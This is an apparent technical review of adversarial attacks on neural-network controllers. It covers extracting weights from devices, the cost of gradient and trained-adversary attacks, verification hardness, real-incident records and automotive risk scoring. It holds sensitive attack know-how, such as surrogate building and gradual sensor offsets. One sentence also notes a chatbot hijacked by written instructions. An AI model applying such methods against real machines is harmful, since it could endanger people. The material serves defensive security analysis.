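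Quantisation interferes more with attacks that query the quantised network directly than with attacks transferred from a full-precision copy. Costa and Pinto ran one version of the Square Attack on the 8-bit network itself and left it with 82.3% accuracy. When they ran the same attack on the full-precision network and transferred the results, accuracy fell to 29.9%. An attacker with a good copy may therefore do better to develop the attack on the copy than to query the device. For a controller, 8-bit arithmetic alone is probably weak protection. Sensors are noisy and plausibility checks have to allow for that, so the perturbation budget is often many rounding steps wide.

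### When the weights are available anyway

If a developer publishes a controller and its trained weights, as happened with OpenVLA, anyone can download them and compute exact gradients, so attackers can skip the work described above.

An attacker can sometimes succeed with only the published part of a network. Developers often adapt a public pretrained model to their own task, so an attacker who recognises the model already has weights close to the adapted ones. The attack on OpenVLA's visual encoder by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, did not need the weights of the language model behind it. How well such an attack works on a private controller depends on how much the developer changed the shared part, which an outsider may not know.

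Manufacturers usually keep the weights in commercial products private, but every unit sold contains them. A microcontroller typically runs its network from flash memory, and someone with the device may be able to copy that memory if the manufacturer hasn't blocked access to it. Integer weights are not much of an obstacle because, as Costa and Pinto describe, an attacker who also has the scaling factors can convert them back to ordinary numbers and compute gradients on the result. The attack then has to work despite rounding, like any other attack transferred from a full-precision network.

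Encrypting the stored model prevents simple copying. Nakai and colleagues treat encryption as a basic precaution, but cite earlier work in which researchers reconstructed networks from a chip's processing time and electromagnetic emissions. Such reconstruction requires measuring equipment and expertise rather than computing power.

An attacker usually needs only one unit, because a manufacturer normally installs the same network in every unit of a product. Huckelberry and colleagues point out that many embedded devices are difficult or impossible to update, so an attack prepared on one could keep working on the others for years. Encrypting the weights wouldn't have stopped them from building their surrogate, since they never read the weights. If the weights are encrypted, an attacker who has a unit can't simply copy the file, but can still make a less accurate copy of the network with a few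 hours of queries and a training run.

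## Whether cheap attacks show the worst damage

Many neural controllers are small enough for an ordinary processor to compute a harmful input change in time, but a wrong command doesn't necessarily cause a crash. Engineers who test a controller with FGSM, which takes a few milliseconds or less per command on small networks, learn only how the controller responds to FGSM. An attack that needs more computation might do far more damage, which the test would not reveal.

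### One wrong command and a sequence of them

As in the drone example, a stable feedback loop keeps correcting errors. Suppose a controller removes 20% of any error in each control period, and an attacker can add an error of d. If the attacker does this once, the error shrinks to 0.8d after one period and to about 0.11d after ten. If the attacker does it in every period, the error grows towards:

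d + 0.8d + 0.64d + … = d / (1 − 0.8) = 5d

If the machine fails at an error of 3d, a test that alters one command will never reveal the failure.

In this example the attacker only has to push in the same direction each time. With most real controllers, the most harmful change at one moment depends on the state of the machine, which depends on all the earlier changes. An attacker who picks the worst change for each command separately may achieve little. Schott and colleagues discuss an attack that disturbs a machine's state to change its next decision. The attack usually makes the machine oscillate, for example between left and right, without much effect on its overall behaviour.

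Trying every sequence of altered readings is impractical even for simple tasks. In Cart Pole, a standard exercise, a controller reads four numbers and pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. If the attacker raises or lowers each reading by the full budget at each of 15 steps, there are 2⁶⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹⁸. Because the controller outputs only left or right, there are only 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible sequences of commands. Searching for a harmful sequence of commands and then for readings that produce it takes much less work.

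### The cost of each family of attacks

Schott and colleagues describe the cost of an attack with two lists of three numbers:

C_init = (steps, forward passes, backward passes)

C_exec = (steps, forward passes, backward passes)

C_init covers the preparation, and C_exec covers the attack itself over one run of the machine. The first number in each list is how many times the attacker does the calculation, and the other two are how many passes each calculation takes. T is the number of commands in the run. Plus signs replace counts that vary too much to state: + for iterative methods, ++ for slower ones or ones that need repeated interaction with the machine, and +++ for training an additional model.

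| Family | C_init | C_exec |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step (FGSM) | (0, 0, 0) | (T, 1, 1) |
| Iterated gradient steps (PGD) | (0, 0, 0) | (T, +, +) |
| Slowest iterated attacks (AutoAttack) | (0, 0, 0) | (T, ++, ++) |
| Search by queries, without gradients | (0, 0, 0) | (T, ++, 0) |
| Universal perturbation | (++, 1, 1) | (T, 0, 0) |
| Trained adversary | (+++, 1, 1) | (T, 1, 0) |

A trained adversary, the kind of adversarial policy described earlier, learns by reinforcement learning (trial and error). It earns a reward whenever the victim does badly, so it learns to plan several steps ahead. Training it requires a simulator or a copy of the machine, but not the victim's weights.

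The table has no row for searching over whole trajectories. Such a search would be among the attacks that need the most computing power, because the attacker has to simulate many steps to judge each candidate and usually has to start over for each new situation.

Schott and colleagues also suggest combining an attack's computation into a single number, counting each backward pass as two forward passes. That ratio is right for training, but in an attack a backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass, so their formula overstates the computation in a gradient step by about half.

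The plus signs rank the families but don't show whether a laptop can run an attack. Suppose an attacker trains an adversary the size of the ACAS Xu network, with 13,000 weights, for 10 million simulated steps. If the training algorithm also uses a value network of that size and goes over each step ten times, the arithmetic takes about 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOPs, or 13 minutes on the modest laptop core assumed earlier. Simulating the machine and running the rest of the software would probably take longer than the arithmetic, but the attacker still wouldn't need an accelerator.

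An attacker can also aim at long-term damage with a single backward pass, by taking a gradient step on a value network, which estimates future reward. Some training algorithms produce a value network alongside the network that chooses the commands. A manufacturer has no reason to install the value network in a product, so an attacker who copies the product's memory may not get it. However, Schott and colleagues describe a method for training a substitute on recordings of the victim in operation.

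### The smallest noise that causes a failure

Measuring how close these attacks come to the worst case requires computing the worst case, which Krish and colleagues did for controllers that choose from a short list of commands. Their method builds a tree whose nodes are states of the machine and whose branches are commands. At every node, a verification program finds the smallest change to the readings that would make the network choose each of the other commands. A trajectory's noise is the largest change required at any step.

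The search always extends whichever branch needs the least noise so far, so the first branch to reach a failure uses the smallest noise that can cause one. Even if the search stops early, noise below the level it has reached cannot cause a failure from that starting state within the number of steps allowed.

Krish and colleagues tested four tasks and measured noise as a percentage of each reading's possible range. Noise of 0.1% was enough to cause a failure in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. It took 0.6% in ACAS Xu, or about 385 feet in distance and 2.3 degrees in each angle, and 1.6% in Cart Pole. In aircraft rejoin, where an aircraft must hold formation near a leader without coming too close, it took 7.2%, or up to 72 feet of error in position. The paper's abstract mentions failures from noise under 1%, but that was true in only two of the four tasks.

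Every failure needed small amounts of noise at more than one step. Most of the unsafe trajectories for ACAS Xu and aircraft rejoin needed noise at more than 75% of the steps, while most of those for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander needed it at fewer than half. A larger change at a single step might also have caused a failure.

The researchers then ran 50 trials of each of three existing attacks on Cart Pole, from starting states where the tree search had found a failure at 1.6%.

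| Attack | Smallest noise with any success | Noise at which every trial succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Trained adversary | 1.65% | 2.5% |
| Critical Point Attack | 13.2% | 18.5% |
| Strategic Attack | 14.7% | 23.9% |

The Strategic Attack applies PGD at moments when the controller strongly prefers one command. The Critical Point Attack uses a model of the task to choose which consecutive steps to alter. An engineer who tested the controller with either attack would conclude that it tolerates at least eight times as much noise as it does. The trained adversary came very close to the true minimum.

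The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two weaker attacks, which were designed to alter few steps rather than to use little noise. These attacks altered about eight of the 15 steps, while the trained adversary could alter all of them. But the tree search found failures that needed noise at only six steps, so altering few steps doesn't by itself require a large noise budget. Cart Pole is also a very simple task, and on a harder one the noise a trained adversary needs may be further above the minimum.

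The main text of the paper gives no running times, but the settings show why the method takes much more work than a gradient step. The verification program can check only one noise level at a time, so the search repeatedly halves the interval until it finds the answer to within 0.01% of the range. This takes about 14 checks for each alternative command, or about 56 for a state in ACAS Xu, which has four alternatives, and about 210 for a state in aircraft rejoin, which has 15. The number of branches can also grow exponentially with the number of steps.

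The steps above find the minimum noise for one starting state. To find the most vulnerable starting state, Krish and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose each new trial. On ACAS Xu, it took about 110 searches to come close to the lowest noise found anywhere, while random sampling took more than 200. Because this step only samples starting states, it isn't guaranteed to find the most vulnerable one.

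### Searching over continuous commands

The tree search doesn't work for a controller that outputs a continuous quantity, such as motor torque. The aircraft rejoin task originally had continuous commands, and Krish and colleagues replaced them with 16 fixed combinations of rudder and throttle. When they fed the harmful readings to the original continuous controller, the aircraft came closer together but never collided.

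Four of the same researchers helped to develop an attack that does handle continuous commands. Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-One Attack*, combine two kinds of search. The outer loop is gradient-free: it tries a plan, observes how much reward the victim loses over the run, and adjusts the plan. The inner loop uses gradients, with a method such as PGD, to find suitable changes to the readings. (The name refers to the two kinds of search, which mathematicians call zeroth-order and first-order.)

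One way to give the outer loop fewer numbers to choose is to have it pick the commands that the victim should issue, while the inner loop finds readings that produce them. Schott and colleagues describe an earlier attack that divides the work this way, with a trained network picking the target command. In Half Cheetah, the simulated two-legged runner that Bak and colleagues attacked, the victim takes 17 readings and issues six commands, so an outer loop that picks commands chooses about a third as many numbers as one that picks readings.

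Against a Half Cheetah controller with the best defence then available, the Zero-One Attack degraded performance by 195% more than the best earlier attack, or nearly three times as much. Bak and colleagues also let the attacker shift when the controller runs within each control period. Real-time software usually guarantees that a controller runs once per period, but not that the runs are evenly spaced. When the attack also shifted the timing, it did 522% more damage than the earlier one. An attack on the network's inputs alone would miss this timing weakness, no matter how many gradient steps it took.

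The inner loop alone takes about as much computation as ordinary PGD, and the attacker has to repeat it for every plan that the outer loop tries. The extra computation showed that a defence that had withstood earlier attacks was much weaker than it looked.

Defences often fail this way because developers train the controller against one particular attack. Schott and colleagues warn that a controller trained against a fixed adversary can become resistant only to that adversary's changes. The retrained controller also takes the machine into different states, which the old adversary was not trained on and may handle badly. A manufacturer who retrains a controller and tests it again with the same adversary can therefore see an improvement that would disappear against a new one. Each new version of the controller needs a newly trained adversary, which increases the computing power needed for testing.

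### When the worst attack is easy to compute

Sometimes the worst sequence of changes takes almost no computation to find. *Adversarial Examples for Model-Based Control* (Li, Topcu and Chinchali, 2022) attacks a controller that charges and discharges a battery on an electricity grid according to a forecast of demand. The controller is a linear quadratic regulator, not a neural network. It uses a linear model of the battery to pick the commands that minimise the sum of the squared deviations from a half-full battery and the squared amounts of charging and discharging.

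The attacker alters the forecast. Because the system is linear, the commands change in proportion to the error in the forecast, and the extra cost is quadratic:

extra cost = eᵀΨe

Here e lists the change to each hour's forecast, and Ψ is a matrix that depends only on the battery's dynamics and the cost function. If the size of e (the square root of its summed squares) is at most δ, the largest possible extra cost is δ²λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of Ψ. The attacker reaches this maximum by choosing e along the matching eigenvector, the direction that Ψ stretches most. This direction doesn't depend on the forecast or the battery's charge, so the attacker can compute it once and reuse it, like a universal perturbation.

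In the experiment with real demand data, the forecast covered 120 hours, so Ψ is a 120 × 120 matrix. A laptop could build it and find the eigenvector in a few milliseconds. With δ set to 2, 7 and 20, the attack raised the cost by an average of 85%, 1,000% and 8,500%, respectively. Li and colleagues describe the changes to the forecast as tiny to the human eye. The cost consists of squared deviations and commands, so an 8,500% increase, to 86 times the original cost, corresponds to deviations and commands only about nine times as large.

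FGSM would fail here because the controller's commands are already optimal for the true forecast, so the gradient at that forecast is zero, as it was for the squared loss in the drone example. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their gradient approximation fails for this reason. An attacker who started with a random change and took many steps would find the eigenvector.

The damage also depends on the attack's goal. With the same limits on the forecast, Li and colleagues computed attacks that aimed to increase the largest single command. The largest of the three raised it by 53% on average, but these attacks did not necessarily raise the overall cost. A battery that has to stay within power limits could therefore pass a test that looked only at cost and still be vulnerable.

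### Why proof costs more than attack

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so once it is known which ReLUs output zero, the remaining problem is linear and ordinary software solves it quickly. The 300 ReLUs of the ACAS Xu network have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of settings, or about 10⁹⁰. When the inputs can vary only slightly, most ReLUs have only one possible setting, so verification programs can rule out nearly all the combinations. In the worst case, though, the number left to try grows exponentially with the size of the network.

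Krish and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any allowed input leads to a forbidden output. Checking a proposed input is easy, since it takes one run of the network. Finding one can be very hard, because ReLUs can imitate logic. If x, y and z are each 0 or 1, the expression

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z)

equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The expression 1 − x turns "true" into "false". With these two parts, a network can represent a long list of logical conditions and output the number that hold. Asking whether the output can reach the full total is then the same as asking whether any combination of inputs satisfies every condition, which is the classic NP-complete problem. Nobody knows a method that solves all such problems in a time that grows only polynomially with their size,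 and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The result also applies to attackers, since no efficient method is certain to find a failure that exists. But an attacker can accept a good guess and stop at the first success, whereas a proof of safety has to rule out every possible failure.

An exact solver can take far longer than PGD to attack a real controller. *ReLUSyn* (Kashyap, Iqbal and colleagues, 2021) used an exact solver to find the smallest input changes that would alter a network's output. For a network that sets insulin doses, with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, the solver found about 7,000 successful changes in under a second. For an ACAS Xu network with five hidden layers, it found about 40 in 7,000 seconds, or roughly one every three minutes, and some cases timed out. By the operation count given earlier, ten steps of PGD on a network of about this size take 26 microseconds.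 Unlike PGD, the solver can also prove that no successful change exists within the attacker's limits.

Kashyap and colleagues examined one output at a time, but a proof about the machine has to follow the whole control loop. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) describes an attempt to prove that aircraft using these networks never collide, assuming perfect sensors. The attempt failed over the full range of speeds because the researchers found collisions that involved no attacker. The proof succeeded when they limited the aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and rounded the network's inputs, for example to the nearest 250 feet in position. They divided the possible situations into many parts, and the slowest took 63 seconds to check. At slightly lower speeds, from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they again found a collision.

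That proof doesn't cover an attacker who alters the readings, which would add many more possibilities at every step. Few tools can verify a whole loop yet. Sasaki et al. (2026) report that four such tools took part in that year's friendly competition, which had 12 benchmark problems.

### How much computation a tester needs

If a manufacturer can't get a proof, it has to rely on attacking its own controller. The control period is a poor guide to how long those attacks should run, because someone who prepares an attack in advance can spend months on it after the product goes on sale. The manufacturer should use much more computation than the total available to the strongest attacker in the threat model, because it has to look for failures in every situation, while an attacker needs to find only one.

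A tester can cheaply match an attacker who has an ordinary computer. Eight fast processor cores, at 50 billion FLOPs a second each, complete about 10¹⁸ FLOPs in a month. A rented data-centre processor that sustains 10 trillion FLOPs a second does the same work in 29 hours, for about $200 at the rental price quoted earlier. Repeating this for 100 starting situations would cost about $20,000. These estimates assume that the tester can run enough simulations at once to keep the processor busy. If the simulator is too slow for that, its speed will determine the cost.

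A manufacturer testing its own controller also has the weights, the value network and an accurate simulator, which an outsider can't get through computing power alone. The manufacturer therefore doesn't need queries or a surrogate.

How the tester divides the computing budget matters as much as its size. On Cart Pole, an attack that repeated PGD at well-chosen moments missed failures that a trained adversary found with about a ninth of the noise. It makes sense to run FGSM first, because a controller that fails it needs no further testing. Most of the remaining budget should go to newly trained adversaries and searches over whole trajectories, with goals that correspond to physical damage. For a small controller with a short list of commands, the tester can run the tree search for as long as the budget allows and publish the noise level it reached as a guaranteed minimum for each starting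 state tested.

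## Whether an attacker with access needs gradients at all

A tester computes gradients to find weaknesses in a network, but an attacker wants the machine to misbehave and may not care how. To change a controller's input, the attacker must reach the sensor, the link that carries its data or the scene in front of it. With that access, the attacker can often replace the reading, delay it or overwrite the command with very little computation.

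Let U be the set of commands that the actuators will accept. An attacker who alters the input within the budget can cause only commands of the form u(x + δ), and all of these belong to U. An attacker who writes to the actuators can choose any command in U, so:

largest harm from altering the input ≤ largest harm from writing the command

The same is true of whole sequences of commands. An attacker who can replace a reading outright can also do at least as much harm as one who can change it by at most ε, although finding the worst replacement may take a search. A gradient is therefore most useful when something keeps the attacker's changes within ε, such as a plausibility check, a person watching the video feed or the attacker's limited ability to alter the scene.

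How much a gradient helps an attacker also depends on the number of inputs. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of equal size m, FGSM shifts the output by ε · m · n. If the attacker instead raises or lowers each input by ε at random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is about ε · m · √n. Knowing the gradient multiplies the shift by about √n, which is about 2 for the five inputs of the ACAS Xu network and 168 for the 28,224 inputs of the Atari network.

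An attacker who can alter physical readings seldom has to guess how to change them. Anyone can work out that a drone will descend if its height reading is too high. In the drone example, an attacker who can change only the height error, by at most 0.05, lowers the command from 0.14 to 0.04, and using the gradient leads to exactly the same change. When the input is an image, an attacker can't work out by intuition which pixels to brighten.

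### Phishing pages, spam and a contest

The title of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* grew out of a research seminar in July 2022, where some attendees from industry said that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese and colleagues first looked for counterexamples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. They found no incident that resulted from adversarial examples or computing gradients.

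Apruzzese and colleagues then examined three systems. The first was a security company's phishing detector, which used deep learning to recognise fraudulent copies of websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers studied a small subset of the rest and published screenshots of 100 evasive pages, which used tricks that had been known for decades.

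*Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, PromptRiskDB's third-party copy of a record in MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI, appears to describe the same pages. It lists 25 restyled company names, 23 blurred logos and 20 cropped ones, among other changes. All the changes listed add up to 147, so if they refer to those 100 pages, some pages had more than one change.

The sample could have missed gradient-based attacks because it contained only pages near the detector's decision boundary. It might well include attacks that stop as soon as they cross the boundary, as DeepFool does, but it would exclude any that pushed the detector to a confident "harmless", so no expert would have checked those pages. The study shows that simple tricks were common among pages near the boundary, but it is weaker evidence about pages the detector confidently misclassified.

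The second case was Facebook's spam detection system, which has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the system through many queries. Deep learning is used mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. Because the verdict is delayed and combines results from several layers, an attacker can't easily tell which change made a difference.

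The third was a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Ranking attacks by queries alone leaves out the time people spent thinking, and so does ranking them by FLOPs.

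Researchers rarely count that time. Apruzzese and colleagues counted 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among the 1,549 at the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars, and those figures covered expenses rather than human effort.

elShehaby and Matrawy and *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* both cite this work for the absence of real attackers who compute gradients, but they add no independent evidence.

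### What practitioners report

Grosse and colleagues collected answers from 271 practitioners to an anonymous questionnaire of 43 questions. They asked who could access the training data, the model and the inputs it receives in use. Companies generally either let people query a model and see its outputs or give no access.

The survey also found that data in industry often has fewer features than the data researchers attack. Having fewer features reduces the advantage of a gradient over guessing, according to the √n rule, at least when the inputs are not images. It also makes finite differences quicker for an attacker who can query the model.

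In the survey *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), practitioners reported some cases of evasion, in which an attacker alters an input to cause an error, and of poisoning, but ordinary security incidents were more common. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (2024) combined earlier reports with new ones into a database of 32 AI security incidents, many of which stemmed from neglect of established security practices. Neither finding shows how many of the attackers computed anything.

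### The review of eight cases

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that an attacker who knows everything about a model probably has easier ways to do harm. For example, someone who can alter a medical scan undetected could more easily alter the patient's record. Based on their own judgement rather than measurements, they rate white-box evasion "impractical" and evasion with partial or no knowledge of the model "realistic".

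They tested the argument on eight well-documented cases, mostly from MITRE's catalogue. They had already excluded attacks that relied only on human effort, which should have favoured algorithmic ones. Even so, the two cases closest to the attacks on controllers were academic demonstrations: a printed patch on a hat that defeats face recognition, and a universal perturbation that defeats voice recognition when played while someone speaks. The case with a large confirmed loss was a fraud against a Chinese government tax office. The attackers used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a facial recognition check and obtained $77 million through false invoices.

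An attack on the Cylance antivirus program more closely resembles an attack on an embedded product. Researchers took the program apart, found the list it used to avoid false alarms, and inserted strings from that list into malicious files, which the program then classified as harmless. They needed full knowledge of the product, which they got because the company sold it to home users, but the attack itself only required copying text.

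### How far the evidence applies to controllers

None of the eight cases involves a controller, and neither do the three systems that Apruzzese and colleagues examined. Guessing also suits phishing and spam unusually well, because a criminal can send thousands of variants and still profit if most fail. Someone trying to crash a particular vehicle may get one attempt, and a failure could alert the owner, so they have a reason to prepare carefully, perhaps with gradients.

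Knowledge of the model is also easier to obtain. Grosse and colleagues asked about the access that companies give, whereas a buyer can dismantle a drone without anyone's permission. Raff and colleagues recognise this exception, finding robust networks most useful after a data theft or where users hold a copy of the model and can reverse-engineer it, as with controllers in products. The published version of the review also limits its ratings to the average company and says they don't settle what is plausible for a specific actor or use.

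Their cost model shows how much the application matters. It compares an ordinary model with one trained to resist attacks, and assumes that attacks always succeed against the ordinary model but cause errors in the resistant one only at its normal error rate. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the fraction of inputs that are attacks, and r the cost of an error under attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error. Leaving out training costs, the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting for the resistant model is:

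z = r · p · A / (1 − p + r · p)

In their example, the two errors do equal harm, A is 95% and 1% of inputs are attacks, so z is 0.95 percentage points. For a controller, r could be enormous, because the feedback loop corrects most ordinary errors. If an ordinary wrong command costs one cent and an attack causes a crash costing $1 million, r is 100 million. If a whole attack counts as one command, one attack in 10 billion commands then gives almost the same z, 0.94 points. At 50 commands a second, that is about one attack in six years of continuous operation. Assuming that every attack causes a crash is far too pessimistic, but a low rate of attacks doesn't by itself make the risk negligible.

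The argument that an attacker will choose the easiest route applies to any system, because it depends on the attacker's options rather than the type of model. Nguyen and colleagues' tests on cars support it. Overwriting the steering command disturbed the steering more than ten steps of PGD did and took almost no extra processing, although delaying frames had much less effect.

### Whether crude changes are easier to detect

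One reply is that attackers need gradients to avoid detection, and the phishing case gives this some support. According to PromptRiskDB, the altered logos got past the model that compares a page's appearance with known brands, but other parts of the detector caught the pages.

A computed change would have had to pass those other parts too. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) criticises researchers for assuming that an attack can bypass any defence outside the model. FGSM uses only the network's loss, so it doesn't keep the altered reading consistent with a second sensor. The attacker can add a term for each check, but has to know what the checks are. In Roy and colleagues' search, every successful attack on three inputs against their most vulnerable network failed a standard check for unusual values.

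Simple changes can also be gradual. Suppose an attacker adds an offset to the drone's height error and increases that offset by 0.001 with each reading. At 50 readings a second, it reaches 0.05 in one second and 3 in a minute. A check that compares each reading with the previous one may find nothing unusual. Meanwhile, the controller keeps the false reading near zero, which moves the drone away from its target height by almost the whole offset. A second height sensor would reveal the discrepancy, but it would detect a computed offset of the same size equally well.

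The reply is stronger for images. A person watching a video feed would probably notice a substituted picture, but might miss a change of 8/255 in each pixel. The difference matters only if someone is watching or another system compares the image with something else. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) points out that real attackers don't have to keep their changes imperceptible. On an unattended robot, an obvious change may work for as long as the attacker needs. Hiding the altered input also doesn't hide its visible effects, such as a vehicle leaving its lane.

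### The record of real incidents

A second reply is that gradient-based attacks may happen without anyone recognising them. *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?* (Tuovinen and Halunen, 2024) describes a November 2023 search of four databases of AI incidents or vulnerabilities and two of general cybersecurity incidents. Tuovinen and Halunen looked for reliably reported events in which someone deliberately exploited a weakness in an AI component and caused demonstrable harm.

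Six incidents met all the conditions. Twitter users provoked Microsoft's chatbot Tay into posting abuse, and others hijacked a bot by writing instructions to it. People evaded automated moderation on Facebook and TikTok. The remaining two were the Chinese tax fraud, which Raff and colleagues also count, and malicious code in a component of PyTorch. None involved a controller, and there is no mention of gradients in the summaries.

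Another 27 incidents partly met the conditions, and 8 possibly did. These included attacks on autonomous vehicles and customer service robots, but most of the 27 were demonstrations by people with no malicious intent. Tuovinen and Halunen warn that self-driving cars may appear often because they get so much attention from researchers and journalists.

They offer four explanations for the small total: few such attacks happen, victims don't report them, reports don't reach these databases, or the search missed them. They suspect all four contribute. They found no relevant incidents in the general cybersecurity databases, perhaps because their maintainers don't treat weaknesses in AI as vulnerabilities.

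A small change to a controller's input also leaves no obvious trace. Unless the machine records its raw sensor data, an investigator may see only that the network gave a bad command, which is what an ordinary error would look like.

An empty record still limits how many attacks there could have been. If each attack has a probability d of being recognised and entering the record, the chance that N independent attacks leave no entry is:

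(1 − d)ᴺ

Nobody has measured d, the probability that an attack on a controller is detected. If d is 10%, the chance of an empty record falls below 5% after 29 attacks, and if d is 1%, it does so after 299. An empty record is therefore unlikely if there have been thousands of attacks, unless detection is extremely poor, but dozens could have gone undetected.

These searches found no documented gradient-based attack by a malicious actor on a controller in service, but Tuovinen and Halunen's search ended in November 2023 and doesn't cover later attacks. The lack of cases is a reason to rate such attacks as less likely than ordinary intrusions. It is weak evidence of how difficult they are, because an attacker who has an easier option may never try the harder one.

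### Three attackers compared

How much a gradient helps an attacker depends on what the attacker can access. The table has two rows for an attacker with write access to one sensor channel, because altering a number is very different from altering an image.

| Attacker's access | Option without gradients | What a gradient adds | Whether computation limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene only | False lane lines, blocked view | Much, for a small printed pattern | For the largest models |
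| One channel, numerical reading | Offset, frozen reading | Usually little | No |
| One channel, camera image | Recorded or synthetic image | Concealment | Only for live changes on larger networks |
| Onboard computer | Overwritten commands | Almost nothing | No |

An attacker who can change only the scene has the most reason to use gradients. A patch optimised with gradients caused several times as many collisions as a random pattern against the most vulnerable planner that Bouzidi and colleagues tested. But projected lane lines, which need no optimisation, disturbed the steering of Nguyen and colleagues' car as much as the gradient-based attack FGSM did. Projecting the lines requires a projector and suitable light, whereas a patch only has to be placed in the scene.

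An optimised pattern must also still work when a camera captures it. In a 2024 talk, Mathis Hammel showed an image of a stop sign altered so that a network classified it as a speed limit of 50, with 99.9% confidence. When he photographed the altered image with a smartphone, the network classified it as a stop sign again, with 97.6% confidence. Applying the same change to the sign in a different pose also failed. An attacker can make a pattern more reliable by optimising it over many views, which multiplies the number of gradients needed. But the computation has no deadline, so computing power is a serious obstacle only with the largest models, such as OpenVLA.

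The scene-only attacker may also lack the weights. Raff and colleagues cite a study in which attacks under realistic conditions and with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. This attacker may gain more from a surrogate that closely matches the target than from a faster processor.

An attacker who can write to one numerical channel usually knows from the physics whether to raise or lower the value. A gradient might help if several readings interact in a way that isn't obvious, but when there are few inputs the attacker can also try every combination of directions. ACAS Xu has five inputs, which allow only 32 combinations of "up" and "down". A laptop can even find a harmful sequence of changes for a small controller, so computing power isn't the obstacle.

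An attacker who can write to a camera channel can replace the entire image, which requires no gradients. On Nguyen and colleagues' car, a synthetic image disturbed the steering more than one gradient attack, FGSM, and less than another, PGD. Gradients become valuable when someone would notice a replaced image, as in remote surgery. Even then, computing power matters only if the network is fairly large and the attacker needs a new perturbation for every frame.

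An attacker who controls the onboard computer can send any command the actuators accept, so altering the network's input can't do more harm, though it might help hide the attack. If the machine logs both sensor readings and commands, an investigator can run the logged readings through the network and compare its output with the logged commands. Overwritten commands won't match, but commands the network produced from altered readings will, if the log stores the altered readings. However, an attacker with full control of the computer could probably change the log too, which doesn't require gradients.

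This ranking would change if manufacturers secured the easier routes. Raff and colleagues warn that as a company improves its ordinary security, attacking the model eventually becomes the easiest option. Authenticating the sensor data and the commands would block outsiders who tamper with those links, but the camera's image of a patch placed in front of it would still reach the network as genuine data.

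## How the attacker's hardware enters a severity score

Car makers rate attacks with a procedure called threat analysis and risk assessment, or TARA. An analyst lists the paths an attacker could take, rates how feasible each path is and how much harm it would do, and combines the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. The 2021 standard ISO/SAE 21434 describes the procedure but doesn't prescribe how to rate feasibility.

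Its annex offers three example methods, which *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) compares. One is based only on how the attacker reaches the system, with network access rated High, an adjacent network Medium, local access Low and physical access Very low. Another uses part of CVSS, a scoring system for software vulnerabilities. Only the third, the attack-potential method, accounts for the hardware the attacker needs.

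### Five factors and four bands

Attack potential is a score for the effort an attack requires. The method comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating the security of IT products, and ISO/SAE 21434 adapts it for vehicles. The analyst scores five factors and adds up the points.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
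| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

A sum of 0 to 13 means High feasibility, 14 to 19 Medium, 20 to 24 Low, and 25 or more Very low. A higher sum means lower feasibility because the attack takes more effort.

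These values are Breier and Hou's. Two other papers give similar tables: Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, and Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*. All three tables have the same values for every factor except elapsed time. An attack that takes six months scores 17 points in Breier and Hou's table, 4 in Röttgermann and colleagues' table, and 10 in Abouelnaga and Jakobs's, which describes an earlier research project called EVITA. The published ratings of a lane-keeping attack, discussed below, match Breier and Hou's values for a week and a month. The disagreement matters for attacks computed slowly on a laptop, because the 13-point gap is wider than the whole equipment scale.

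In Abouelnaga and Jakobs's summary, ISO/IEC 18045 also splits the lowest sums into "basic" attack potential (0 to 9 points) and "enhanced-basic" (10 to 13), whereas ISO/SAE 21434 puts both in the High feasibility band.

If several attack paths lead to the same threat, the standard suggests using the most feasible one. The analyst then uses the feasibility and the impact to look up a risk value in a matrix. In the standard's example matrix, a Severe impact gives a risk value of 5 with High feasibility, 3 with Low and 2 with Very low.

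### Whether a graphics processor is standard equipment

In Abouelnaga and Jakobs's summary, standard equipment is what the attacker already has, specialised equipment is what the attacker lacks but can get without noticeable effort, and bespoke equipment is what a manufacturer has to produce specially. A gaming graphics card is therefore standard equipment for an attacker who owns one and specialised equipment for an attacker who would have to buy one. A rented data-centre processor closely fits the description of specialised equipment.

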